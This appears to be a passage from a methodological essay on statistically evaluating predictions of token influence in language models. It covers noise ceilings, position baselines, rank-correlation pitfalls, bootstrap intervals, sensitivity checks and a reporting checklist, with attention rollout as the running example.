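If influential words tend to appear in the same place, removing the effect of position also removes part of their influence. For example, when the relevant records come right before the question, the average measured rank near the end of the prompt reflects those records. Subtracting that average penalises a theory for correctly identifying them. The best solution is to vary where the relevant text appears in the prompts, so that content and position are unrelated. Most of Jin and colleagues' synthetic prompts come close to this, so their measured effects need little correction.

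Subtracting bin means within a single prompt can remove signal even when the relevant text's position varies across prompts. Suppose one sentence contains the answer, and both the theory and the measurement rank all its words at the top. If the sentence fills exactly one bin, the correction subtracts its high average rank from both rankings, and the agreement about that sentence disappears. Subtracting average ranks from other prompts avoids this problem, because the relevant sentence is elsewhere in them.

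Sometimes the model relies more on recent tokens, whatever they are. A theory that predicts this captures a real effect, and a user who wants to know which tokens affected an output would want it included. The correlation corrected for position tests only whether the theory distinguishes between tokens at similar positions, so analysts should report it alongside the original correlation.

### The ceiling from repeated measurements

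The effect of replacing a word depends on the substitute. A theory based only on the original prompt can't predict which substitute the experiment will draw, so this variation limits the correlation any such theory can reach.

Suppose each measurement is the sum of a token's true effect and independent noise, with the same amount of noise in both measurements. If two measurements have a correlation of r, the true effects account for a share r of the variance in each one. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives the highest possible correlation as the square root of this share. Averaging two measurements halves the noise variance, from 1 − r to (1 − r)/2, so the share rises to

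r / (r + (1 − r)/2) = 2r / (1 + r)

The ceilings are therefore

ceiling for one replacement = √r

ceiling for the average of two = √(2r / (1 + r))

ceiling for the average of K = √(Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r))

In the RIFT study, r ranges from 0.59 to 0.71, so the ceiling for the average of two replacements is between √(1.18/1.59) = 0.86 and √(1.42/1.71) = 0.91. RIFT's correlations are 59% to 76% of the ceilings for their datasets, so noise explains only part of the gap between RIFT's correlations and a perfect correlation. With r = 0.62, averaging ten replacements instead of two would raise the ceiling from 0.87 to 0.97.

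Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, study the same calculation for models that predict brain recordings. They warn that researchers often omit the square root. With r = 0.62, omitting it would lower the ceiling from 0.87 to 0.77 and make a theory look closer to perfect than it is. Leaving it out is correct only when the reported score is R², the share of variance explained.

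They also show how the ceiling changes when its assumptions fail. If the two measurements share some noise, the formula counts it as signal and the ceiling is too high. This could happen if both substitutes make the sentence ungrammatical and the model reacts to that. If the true effect differs between measurements, the estimated ceiling is too low. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the original score to the score divided by that bound, capped at 1.

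### Averaging before dividing

With 12 tokens, the agreement between two replacements in a single prompt is very uncertain and can easily be negative. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* sets the ceiling to zero when the agreement is negative. This is reasonable for a single estimate but biases an average upward. If the measurements were pure noise, about half the prompts would still have a positive r by chance, and averaging the ceilings across prompts would give about 0.28 instead of the correct value of 0.

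Dividing each prompt's ρ by its own ceiling is even less reliable, because some of the ceilings will be close to zero. In *Measured or Real?*, for example, Li and Ni (2026) correlated two measures of how difficult images are for a neural network, using about 500 images in each of 100 classes and averaging each measure over two training runs. After the standard correction for noise, the correlation exceeded 1 in magnitude in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. They recommend correcting a correlation only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero.

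Averaging r over the prompts before calculating one ceiling avoids these extreme values, but the ceiling is slightly too high if reliability varies between prompts. Suppose r is 0.9 in half the prompts and 0.3 in the rest. The mean of 0.6 gives a ceiling of 0.87, while the average of the two separate ceilings is 0.83. For most purposes, reporting ρ and the ceiling side by side is safer than reporting their ratio.

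### Why the formula is only approximate for ranks

The derivation applies to Pearson's correlation between scores with additive noise. *Measurement Error and Rank Correlations* (Kitagawa, Nybom and Stuhler, 2018) shows that the effect of noise on ρ and τ depends on how the differences between true values are distributed near zero. If many tokens have almost the same true effect, a little noise reorders them. A transformation such as a logarithm leaves the ranks unchanged, but noise that was independent on the original scale usually isn't independent on the new one. The paper's correction works well with 1,000 observations, far more than the 12 tokens in each of these prompts.

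The formula can be badly wrong when influence is long-tailed. Suppose two of 12 tokens have large effects that every measurement ranks correctly, and the other ten have no effect, so their order is noise. Two measurements then have an expected ρ of 0.42, and the formula gives a ceiling of 0.77 for their average. But averaging doesn't help here, because the ten tokens have no true order to recover. A theory that ranks the top two correctly and gives the others distinct scores still has an expected ρ of only 0.42. If the theory ties the other ten, ordinary ρ rises to 0.65, still well below 0.77.

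The error is probably much smaller in the RIFT study. Among the synthetic tokens outside the relevant records, the rankings from two replacements correlate at 0.29 to 0.43, so their order isn't pure noise. If two relevant tokens always come first and the rankings of the other ten correlate at 0.36, the overall correlation is 0.63 and the ceiling is 0.88. Applying the formula to the ten tokens alone, and then including the two fixed ranks, gives a ceiling of 0.84.

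The published results also allow a check of the formula, which predicts that averaging two replacements multiplies a theory's correlation by √(2/(1 + r)). For the first dataset in the table, the correlation should rise from 0.49 to 0.55, and the actual value is 0.53. The predictions for the other datasets are also slightly too high, by at most 0.03. Jin and colleagues call their ceiling a heuristic because it treats the replacements as equivalent measurements and uses rank correlations.

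### Comparing like with like

On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT's correlations with the averaged effects are 0.68 and 0.67, while the effects of two single replacements correlate with each other at 0.67 and 0.63. The average of two replacements contains less noise than either one, which makes it easier to predict, so these figures don't show that RIFT predicts influence better than an actual experiment does.

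If a correlation is judged against the agreement between single replacements, the prediction should also be compared with a single replacement. RIFT's correlations are then 0.63 and 0.61, or 93% and 96% of the agreement between replacements. Across all nine datasets, the percentage ranges from 77% to 96%.

These percentages can exceed 100% because the second replacement is noisy too. A perfect theory would have a correlation of √r with one replacement. When r is 0.67, √r is 0.82, or 122% of the agreement between replacements. RIFT's correlations are only 61% to 77% of √r. RIFT therefore predicts the result of a replacement almost as well as another replacement does, but it is still far from predicting the true effects perfectly.

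### Marking only the relevant tokens

An indicator baseline scores the tokens known to be relevant as 1 and all others as 0. It shows how much of a correlation can come from separating these two groups without ordering the tokens inside them. It isn't a competing method, because it uses the correct answer.

In the synthetic datasets, the indicator has a ρ of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's 0.52 to 0.63. Part of this advantage comes from the indicator's ties. A record such as "river: M" has two words, so a prompt that depends on one record would have two relevant tokens among the 12. If both have larger effects than all the others, the indicator's ρ is 0.65. For a two-record chain, which has four relevant tokens, it is 0.82. Breaking the ties at random would lower these values to 0.42 and 0.67 on average.

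| Prompts | RIFT | Perfect separation with tied groups | Perfect separation with random order inside groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record to look up | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Chain of two records | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

RIFT clearly beats the random order on prompts with one record to look up, so it must also predict some of the order within the groups. It has almost no advantage on the chain prompts, but there are only 34 of them.

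When the relevant tokens are excluded, RIFT's correlation with measured influence falls to between 0.19 and 0.33 on the remaining synthetic tokens. These tokens' effects are small and noisy, but their reliability of 0.29 to 0.43 would still allow a correlation of roughly 0.67 to 0.78 with the average of two replacements. Most of RIFT's success on these prompts therefore comes from finding the relevant records.

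The results are better on the Wikipedia questions. An indicator that marks the answer word and nearby words from the question reaches correlations of 0.61 and 0.60 for the two models. RIFT reaches 0.68 and 0.67, even though ties favor the indicator. Among the remaining words, RIFT still has correlations of 0.44 and 0.42.

The choice of tokens affects the correlation because relevant words make up a much larger share of the 12 scored tokens than of the full prompt. In a ranking of all 200 or so, separating two relevant tokens from the rest would add very little to ρ. RIFT's correlation over a whole synthetic prompt would probably be closer to its result for the remaining tokens than to 0.55.

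### Signed effects and gradients

When Jin and colleagues use signed instead of absolute effects, RIFT's correlations fall to between 0.29 and 0.47. RIFT still has the highest correlation in all nine datasets, and no baseline exceeds 0.20. These correlations should be compared with their own ceiling, because two measurements of a signed effect may agree more or less closely than two measurements of an absolute one.

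RIFT's advantage is less consistent with gradient influence. Jin and colleagues tested two versions of this measure on the seven synthetic datasets, one based on the logit margin and one on the model's final internal state. RIFT leads on six datasets with one version and five with the other. Rollout matches or beats RIFT for the instruction-tuned 1.7B model and the 4B model in the mixed layout.

On the synthetic prompts, gradient × input has a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.33 with the replacement effects. When two sets of scores correlate at 0.33, no theory's predictions can correlate above 0.82 with both. A theory that does well on one measurement and poorly on the other may therefore still describe the first correctly.

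Gradients also need a different kind of ceiling. Computing a gradient twice on the same prompt gives the same result apart from rounding, so its reliability is 1 and the formula sets no useful limit. Li and Ni face the same problem with language model benchmarks, where repeating a prompt gives identical answers, so they vary the wording of the instructions and the order of the answer options. For a claim about a type of model, the analyst can vary the training seed. Maiorca and colleagues compared ten copies of Pythia-410M trained with different seeds, and each copy's marginal attention correlated at 0.94 with the average of the other nine. They therefore judge the agreement of 0.87 across their 67 models against a ceiling of about 0.94 instead of 1.

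## Uncertainty and checks on the analyst's choices

The value of ρ depends on both the sample of prompts and the analyst's choices about how to analyze them. Confidence intervals describe only the uncertainty from sampling, so the analyst has to repeat the calculation with other, equally reasonable choices to see how much ρ changes.

### The standard error when there is no association

If predicted and measured influence are unrelated and every order of the n tokens is equally likely, ρ averages 0 and has a standard error of

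1/√(n − 1)

If predicted and measured influence are unrelated, the standard error of ρ over n tokens is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.30 for 12 tokens and 0.02 for 2,048. With 12 tokens, chance produces a ρ above 0.5 or below −0.5 about one time in ten, so a single short prompt is very weak evidence. Averaging over N prompts divides the standard error by √N. For 64 prompts of 12 tokens it is about 0.04, so a mean ρ of 0.1 is distinguishable from zero but too small to be useful.

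### Why the formula fails for smooth profiles

The standard deviation of 0.02 is far too small for a position profile, because neighbouring positions have similar influence, which makes some orders more likely than others. Suppose two unrelated profiles each consist of 8 stretches of 256 positions, with almost constant influence within a stretch. Comparing them is like comparing two lists of eight tokens, and ρ has a standard deviation of about 0.37. A ρ of 0.5 is then 1.3 standard deviations from zero, compared with 23 using the formula.

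If the predicted and measured influence curves each rise or fall throughout, ρ is always 1 or −1, however many positions they cover. It then tests only whether the two curves run in the same direction, which a guess would get right half the time.

A permutation test compares the observed ρ with the values obtained after shuffling the data. Shuffling individual positions destroys the smoothness and brings back the misleading 0.02. Some analysts instead shift one profile by a random number of positions and wrap the end around to the start, which keeps neighbours together. This assumes that a profile could equally well begin anywhere, but prompts have a real beginning and end. For two falling curves over 2,048 positions, shifting produces values of ρ between −0.5 and 1, and only the unshifted curve reaches 1. The test then gives a p-value of 1/2,048, although the only evidence is that both curves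 fall.

With several models, a better test is to shuffle whole profiles between them. The analyst computes the mean ρ between each model's predicted and measured profiles, then reassigns the predictions to models at random and recomputes the mean. Each profile stays intact, so smoothness can't create a false result. Four models allow only 24 pairings, so the p-value can't fall below 0.04, but ten models allow over 3.6 million. This test checks whether the theory predicts how models differ. If all the models share a U-shape, mismatched pairs will also have a high ρ, and the analyst can test the shared shape only by comparing the theory with simple rival curves.

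For tokens within prompts, the equivalent is the comparison of mismatched prompts.

### Resampling prompts

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data. To compare two theories:

1. Compute both theories' ρ on every prompt.
2. Draw as many prompts as the dataset contains, with replacement, keeping each prompt's two values together.
3. Average each theory's ρ over the drawn prompts and record the difference.
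4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences as a 95% interval.

For a pooled or profile correlation, step 3 has to recompute the whole correlation from the drawn prompts.

Resampling tokens instead of prompts would usually make the interval too narrow. The 768 scored tokens come from 64 prompts and are not independent, since tokens in the same prompt share its wording, its answer and the model's confidence. Drawing tokens with replacement also duplicates some of them, which creates ties. The same reasoning applies to repeated measurements. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* uses three random sets of changed tokens for each of 200 examples, and its bootstrap draws whole examples to keep the three repeats together.

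Paired differences matter because theories tend to predict well or badly on the same prompts. Suppose each theory's ρ has a standard deviation of 0.30 across 64 prompts, and the two theories' values correlate at 0.8. The paired difference then has a standard error of 0.024, compared with 0.053 if the theories had been tested on separate prompts. A lead of 0.06 is 2.5 standard errors with pairing but only 1.1 without it. The confidence intervals for the two theories' mean ρ can therefore overlap even when one theory is reliably better.

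Jin and colleagues follow this procedure, drawing prompts separately within each task and prompt length to keep the mix the same. They compare RIFT with the widest path, a similar method that scores a token by the weakest link on its best route. On the 4B model, the difference between RIFT and the widest path is −0.01, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.02. The interval for RIFT's lead over attention flow on the same 64 prompts is three times as wide, from 0.57 to 0.72, because attention flow does well and badly on different prompts than RIFT does. They note that these intervals reflect only the sampling of prompts, and that datasets sharing a model aren't independent.

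### Plain averages and Fisher's transformation

Fisher's transformation converts each correlation to

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

The analyst averages the z values and converts the result back. Because the transformation stretches high correlations, it can change which theory comes out ahead:

| | ρ on prompt 1 | ρ on prompt 2 | Plain average | Average after Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
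| Second theory | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Fisher's z-transformation suits averaging several noisy estimates of the same underlying correlation, because the noise in z depends little on how large that correlation is. Prompts normally differ in their true correlations, and the goal is to estimate the average over prompts, so the plain average of ρ is the better default. The plain average also avoids infinite values. z is infinite when ρ is exactly 1, which happens one time in 24 when four tokens are ordered at random.

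Fisher's transformation is more useful for an approximate interval around a single correlation. For Spearman's ρ, the limits on the z scale are

z ± 1.96 × √(1 + ρ²/2) / √(n − 3)

For a ρ of 0.6 on 12 tokens, this formula gives an interval from −0.02 to 0.89. A mean ρ of 0.6 from 64 prompts would give the same interval, because the formula doesn't account for the number of prompts. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, object to using the formula this way for automatic scores of text summaries, because an average of correlations is not a correlation. When they applied it to averages anyway, the nominal 95% intervals contained the correlation from held-out data every time, so the intervals were too wide to be useful.

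### Prompts of very different lengths

A ρ from 10 tokens is much noisier than one from 1,000, which might suggest weighting prompts by length. But noise is only part of the variation. If the true correlation varies between prompts with variance v, a prompt's ρ has a total variance of roughly

v + 1/(n − 1)

With v = 0.04, this is 0.151 for a prompt of 10 tokens and 0.041 for one of 1,000. The most precise average therefore gives the longer prompt 3.7 times the weight of the shorter one, although it has 100 times as many tokens.

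Weighting also changes what the average measures if a theory's accuracy depends on prompt length. Suppose a theory has a ρ of 0.7 on prompts of 20 tokens and 0.3 on an equal number of prompts of 500 tokens. Its average ρ is 0.50 if every prompt counts equally and 0.32 if every token does. The equal-weight average describes the typical prompt, so it is the natural choice for a per-prompt correlation. The analyst can set a minimum length in advance to remove the noisiest values. When lengths vary this much, separate results for short and long prompts are more informative than any single average.

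### Trying every defensible combination

An interval takes the method of analysis as given. A sensitivity check varies it:

1. List the defensible options for each choice before seeing the results. These might be ρ, τ or top-k overlap; average ranks or random tie-breaking; all tokens or all but the first; per-prompt or pooled correlations; and replacement effects or gradients.
2. Remove combinations that answer a different question. For example, a theory of individual prompts doesn't need a profile correlation.
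3. Compute the result for every remaining combination. The list above allows up to 48.
4. Report the range for each statistic, and how often the order of the theories changes.
5. Compare results that differ in only one choice, to find out which choices matter.

Here is a small grid for one made-up prompt of six tokens and two theories, U and V.

| Token | Rank by replacement effect | Rank by gradient | Rank under U | Rank under V |
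|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

With one prompt and no ties, three choices remain, which give 12 combinations. Each cell shows the result for U, then V.

| Influence measure | Tokens ranked | ρ | τ | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | All six | 0.09, 0.77 | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.50 |
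| Replacement | Without token 1 | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.60 | 1, 0.50 |
| Gradient | All six | 0.94, 0.20 | 0.87, 0.20 | 1, 0.50 |
| Gradient | Without token 1 | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.50, 1 |

U leads in eight combinations and V in three, with one tie. U's ρ ranges from 0.09 to 0.94 and V's from 0.20 to 0.77, so an analyst who reported only one row could make either theory look strong or weak.

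Most of the variation comes from the first token. Its gradient is large, but replacing it has little effect. U ranks it first and V ranks it fifth. When it is excluded, U has the higher ρ and τ on both measures. The grid therefore supports the conclusion that U orders the later tokens better and V better predicts replacement effects over the whole prompt, but not that U is better overall.

The eight-to-three majority shouldn't decide the result. ρ and τ nearly always agree, so including both counts almost the same evidence twice, and a longer list of options could produce any ratio. The main result should still come from the combination that best fits the question, chosen in advance. With many prompts, the analyst should also compute the paired interval for each combination, because a change of order between two nearly equal theories may be noise.

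Research on images suggests that such reversals also occur with real data. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, tested attribution methods with many quality metrics on eight datasets. They found that the metrics seem to measure different underlying properties, and that results on one dataset don't necessarily hold on another.

### Evidence from summarisation and translation

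Researchers who evaluate automatic metrics for summaries have studied the same problems in more detail. Several systems summarise the same documents, and the researchers correlate human ratings of the summaries with scores from a metric such as ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary. For a system-level correlation, they average each system's scores and ratings over the documents and then correlate the averages across systems, much like a profile correlation. For a summary-level correlation, they correlate scores with ratings across systems for each document and then average the correlations, like a per-prompt correlation. In one of the datasets that Deutsch and colleagues used in 2021, ROUGE's correlation with human ratings was about 0.6 at the system level and 0.3 at the summary level.

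They also tested which bootstrap method gives trustworthy confidence intervals. For each of three datasets, they randomly split the systems and documents in half 1,000 times. Each time, they computed a 95% interval from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation from the other.

| What the bootstrap resampled | System level | Summary level |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 58–70% | 62–73% |
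| Systems only | 76–81% | 72–73% |
| Both | 82–98% | 88–93% |

The 95% coverage target is too strict, because the correlation in the other half is itself a noisy estimate. Even a perfect 95% interval would contain it only about 83% of the time. Intervals made by resampling only documents still contain it well under 83% of the time, because they ignore the uncertainty about which systems were sampled.

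An interval computed by resampling prompts applies only to the models tested. A claim about transformers in general also has to account for the choice of models. Resampling only a handful of models is too crude to be reliable, so it is better to show the result for each one.

Resampling both systems and documents gave wide confidence intervals. On one dataset with 16 systems and 100 documents, the interval for the system-level τ of one version of ROUGE ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric might put as few as 9% or as many as 54% of system pairs in the wrong order. The intervals were generally higher and narrower with a second set of human ratings of summaries from the same news collection. Deutsch and colleagues suspect this is because the researchers who collected the second set deliberately chose summaries with a wide range of metric scores, which are easier to tell apart. Scoring only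 the tokens with the highest and lowest predicted influence raises a correlation in the same way.

The choice of significance test also affects which differences are detected. One study created a known difference by comparing ROUGE with a degraded version that read only a random part of each summary. A permutation test that randomly swapped the two metrics' scores detected the difference most often. Williams' test, the usual choice for translation metrics, almost never did. On German–English translation metrics, whose correlations with human ratings averaged 0.9, Williams' test found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs. When the study shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, the test found three. Correlations for token influence are often 0.6 or lower, so Williams' test could easily miss real differences there.

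*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) measured ROUGE's correlation with human ratings using only pairs of systems with the small score differences that are common in practice. The best estimate of the correlation on those pairs was close to zero. A theory of token influence could likewise have a good overall ρ that comes entirely from pairs of tokens with very different scores. Computing τ separately for pairs with similar predicted scores would reveal this.

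They also got more precise correlations by averaging the automatic scores over the full test set instead of only the summaries that people had rated. The same approach could help with position profiles, because predictions take so little computation that the analyst can average them over many more prompts than the measurements cover.

These results show how large the effects of such choices can be in a neighbouring field, but the effects may be larger or smaller for token influence, where there are far more items to rank and no human ratings.

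### One predictor across studies

Attention rollout is the prediction that researchers have tested most widely, and its reported correlations vary enormously.

| Study | Model | Measured influence | Items ranked | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnar and Zuidema | Small verb-number classifier | Replacement with a marker | Tokens of a sentence | 0.71 |
| Abnar and Zuidema | Same classifier | Gradient | Tokens of a sentence | 0.54 |
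| Abnar and Zuidema | DistilBERT | Gradient | Tokens of a review | 0.08 to 0.14 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, up to 4B parameters | Replacement with a similar word | 12 chosen tokens | −0.03 to 0.32, by task |
| Herasimchyk and colleagues, with λ estimated | Five ALiBi models | Average gradient | Positions | 0.48 to 0.98 |

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report correlations in the middle of this range. They used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal vectors with those from a reference run. They patched each context token's contribution to the output position and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Over 2,000 examples of 512 tokens, the mean ρ between rollout scores and these drops was 0.49 for GPT-J 6B and 0.47 for Llama-3.1 70B.

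It is unclear which tokens enter that correlation, because the description mentions patching only the highest-ranked ones. The reported standard deviation across examples, 0.04, is too small for a ranking of five tokens, where chance alone would produce about 0.5. Sampling noise would produce roughly 0.04 with all 512 tokens, but then the true correlation would have to be almost the same for every example, even though the examples come from three very different datasets. For comparison, Abnar and Zuidema found standard deviations of about 0.25 for rollout.

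HETA reaches 0.78 and 0.75, but part of its score measures how the output changes when each token is masked, so it isn't a prediction in the sense used here.

Another test by Pramanik and colleagues makes rollout look much worse. They joined a story passage to a science passage that contained the answer to a question, then subtracted the attribution on the story from the attribution on the relevant science words. Rollout had the lowest score of ten methods on all four models, between −0.39 and −0.52. The story always came first, so a bias towards early tokens could explain this. (Five of the other methods score above 2 on every model, although a difference between two shares of one total can't exceed 1, so only the order of the methods is informative.)

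Many differences in design could explain the spread in rollout's correlations:

- Abnar and Zuidema's classifier has no causal mask, while the decoder models do.
- The measurements range from tiny changes in embeddings to whole-word replacements and patched internal vectors.
- Jin and colleagues chose 12 tokens per prompt and placed the relevant ones almost anywhere, while other studies ranked whole sentences or average profiles.
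- Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated λ for each layer instead of fixing it at one half.

Jin and colleagues attribute their low values to rollout's position bias. This is plausible, but no study isolates that effect, because the studies differ from one another in several ways. The clearest evidence for any one cause comes from the first two rows of the table, where Abnar and Zuidema changed only the measurement. Explaining the rest of the spread would require running one model on one set of prompts and separately varying the measurement, the choice of tokens and the position of the relevant text.

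Until then, a statement such as "rollout correlates with influence at about 0.5" describes one experiment. It is not a general property of rollout.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, offer a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution scores. Its items include the exact output explained, the unit that receives a score, whether scores are signed or absolute, how the input was perturbed, and the random seeds. They describe it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It covers the attribution scores, so a study that correlates two sets of scores also has to describe its ranking and averaging.

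A rank correlation may also need other measures beside it. In its test of whether single-token effects add up, *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* reports ρ and cosine similarity together with

magnitude error = Σ|a − b| / (Σ|a| + Σ|b|)

where a is the sum of the single-token effects and b is the actual effect of replacing those tokens together. The error is 0 for a perfect match and at most 1. Weighted sign agreement is the share of the total absolute effect for which the prediction has the correct sign.

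| Prompt tokens left unchanged | ρ | Magnitude error | Cosine similarity | Weighted sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.645 | 0.392 | 0.741 | 0.891 |
| 10% | 0.432 | 0.711 | 0.458 | 0.770 |

In the second row, the sums still have the correct sign for 77% of the effect, but their sizes are badly wrong. A prediction that was six times too large everywhere would have a similar magnitude error (0.71) but a perfect ρ and cosine similarity. The magnitude error is therefore meaningful only when the theory predicts effects in the same units as the measurement.

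A study of predicted token influence should report:

1. the model, the output explained and the output positions
2. how influence was measured, including the substitutes and whether effects are signed or absolute
3. the exact version of the prediction, including its layers, heads and λ
4. which tokens were ranked and how they were chosen
5. the statistic, the treatment of ties and, for top-k overlap, k and the chance level
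6. whether the correlation is per-prompt, pooled or between profiles, how prompts were weighted, and how many had an undefined result
7. a 95% interval, what was resampled, and paired differences between theories
8. the result for a position baseline and the reliability of the measurement
9. magnitude error or sign agreement, if the theory predicts sizes or signs
10. the range of results across other defensible choices, and which choices were fixed in advance

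Publishing both sets of scores for every token would let readers check most of these choices themselves.
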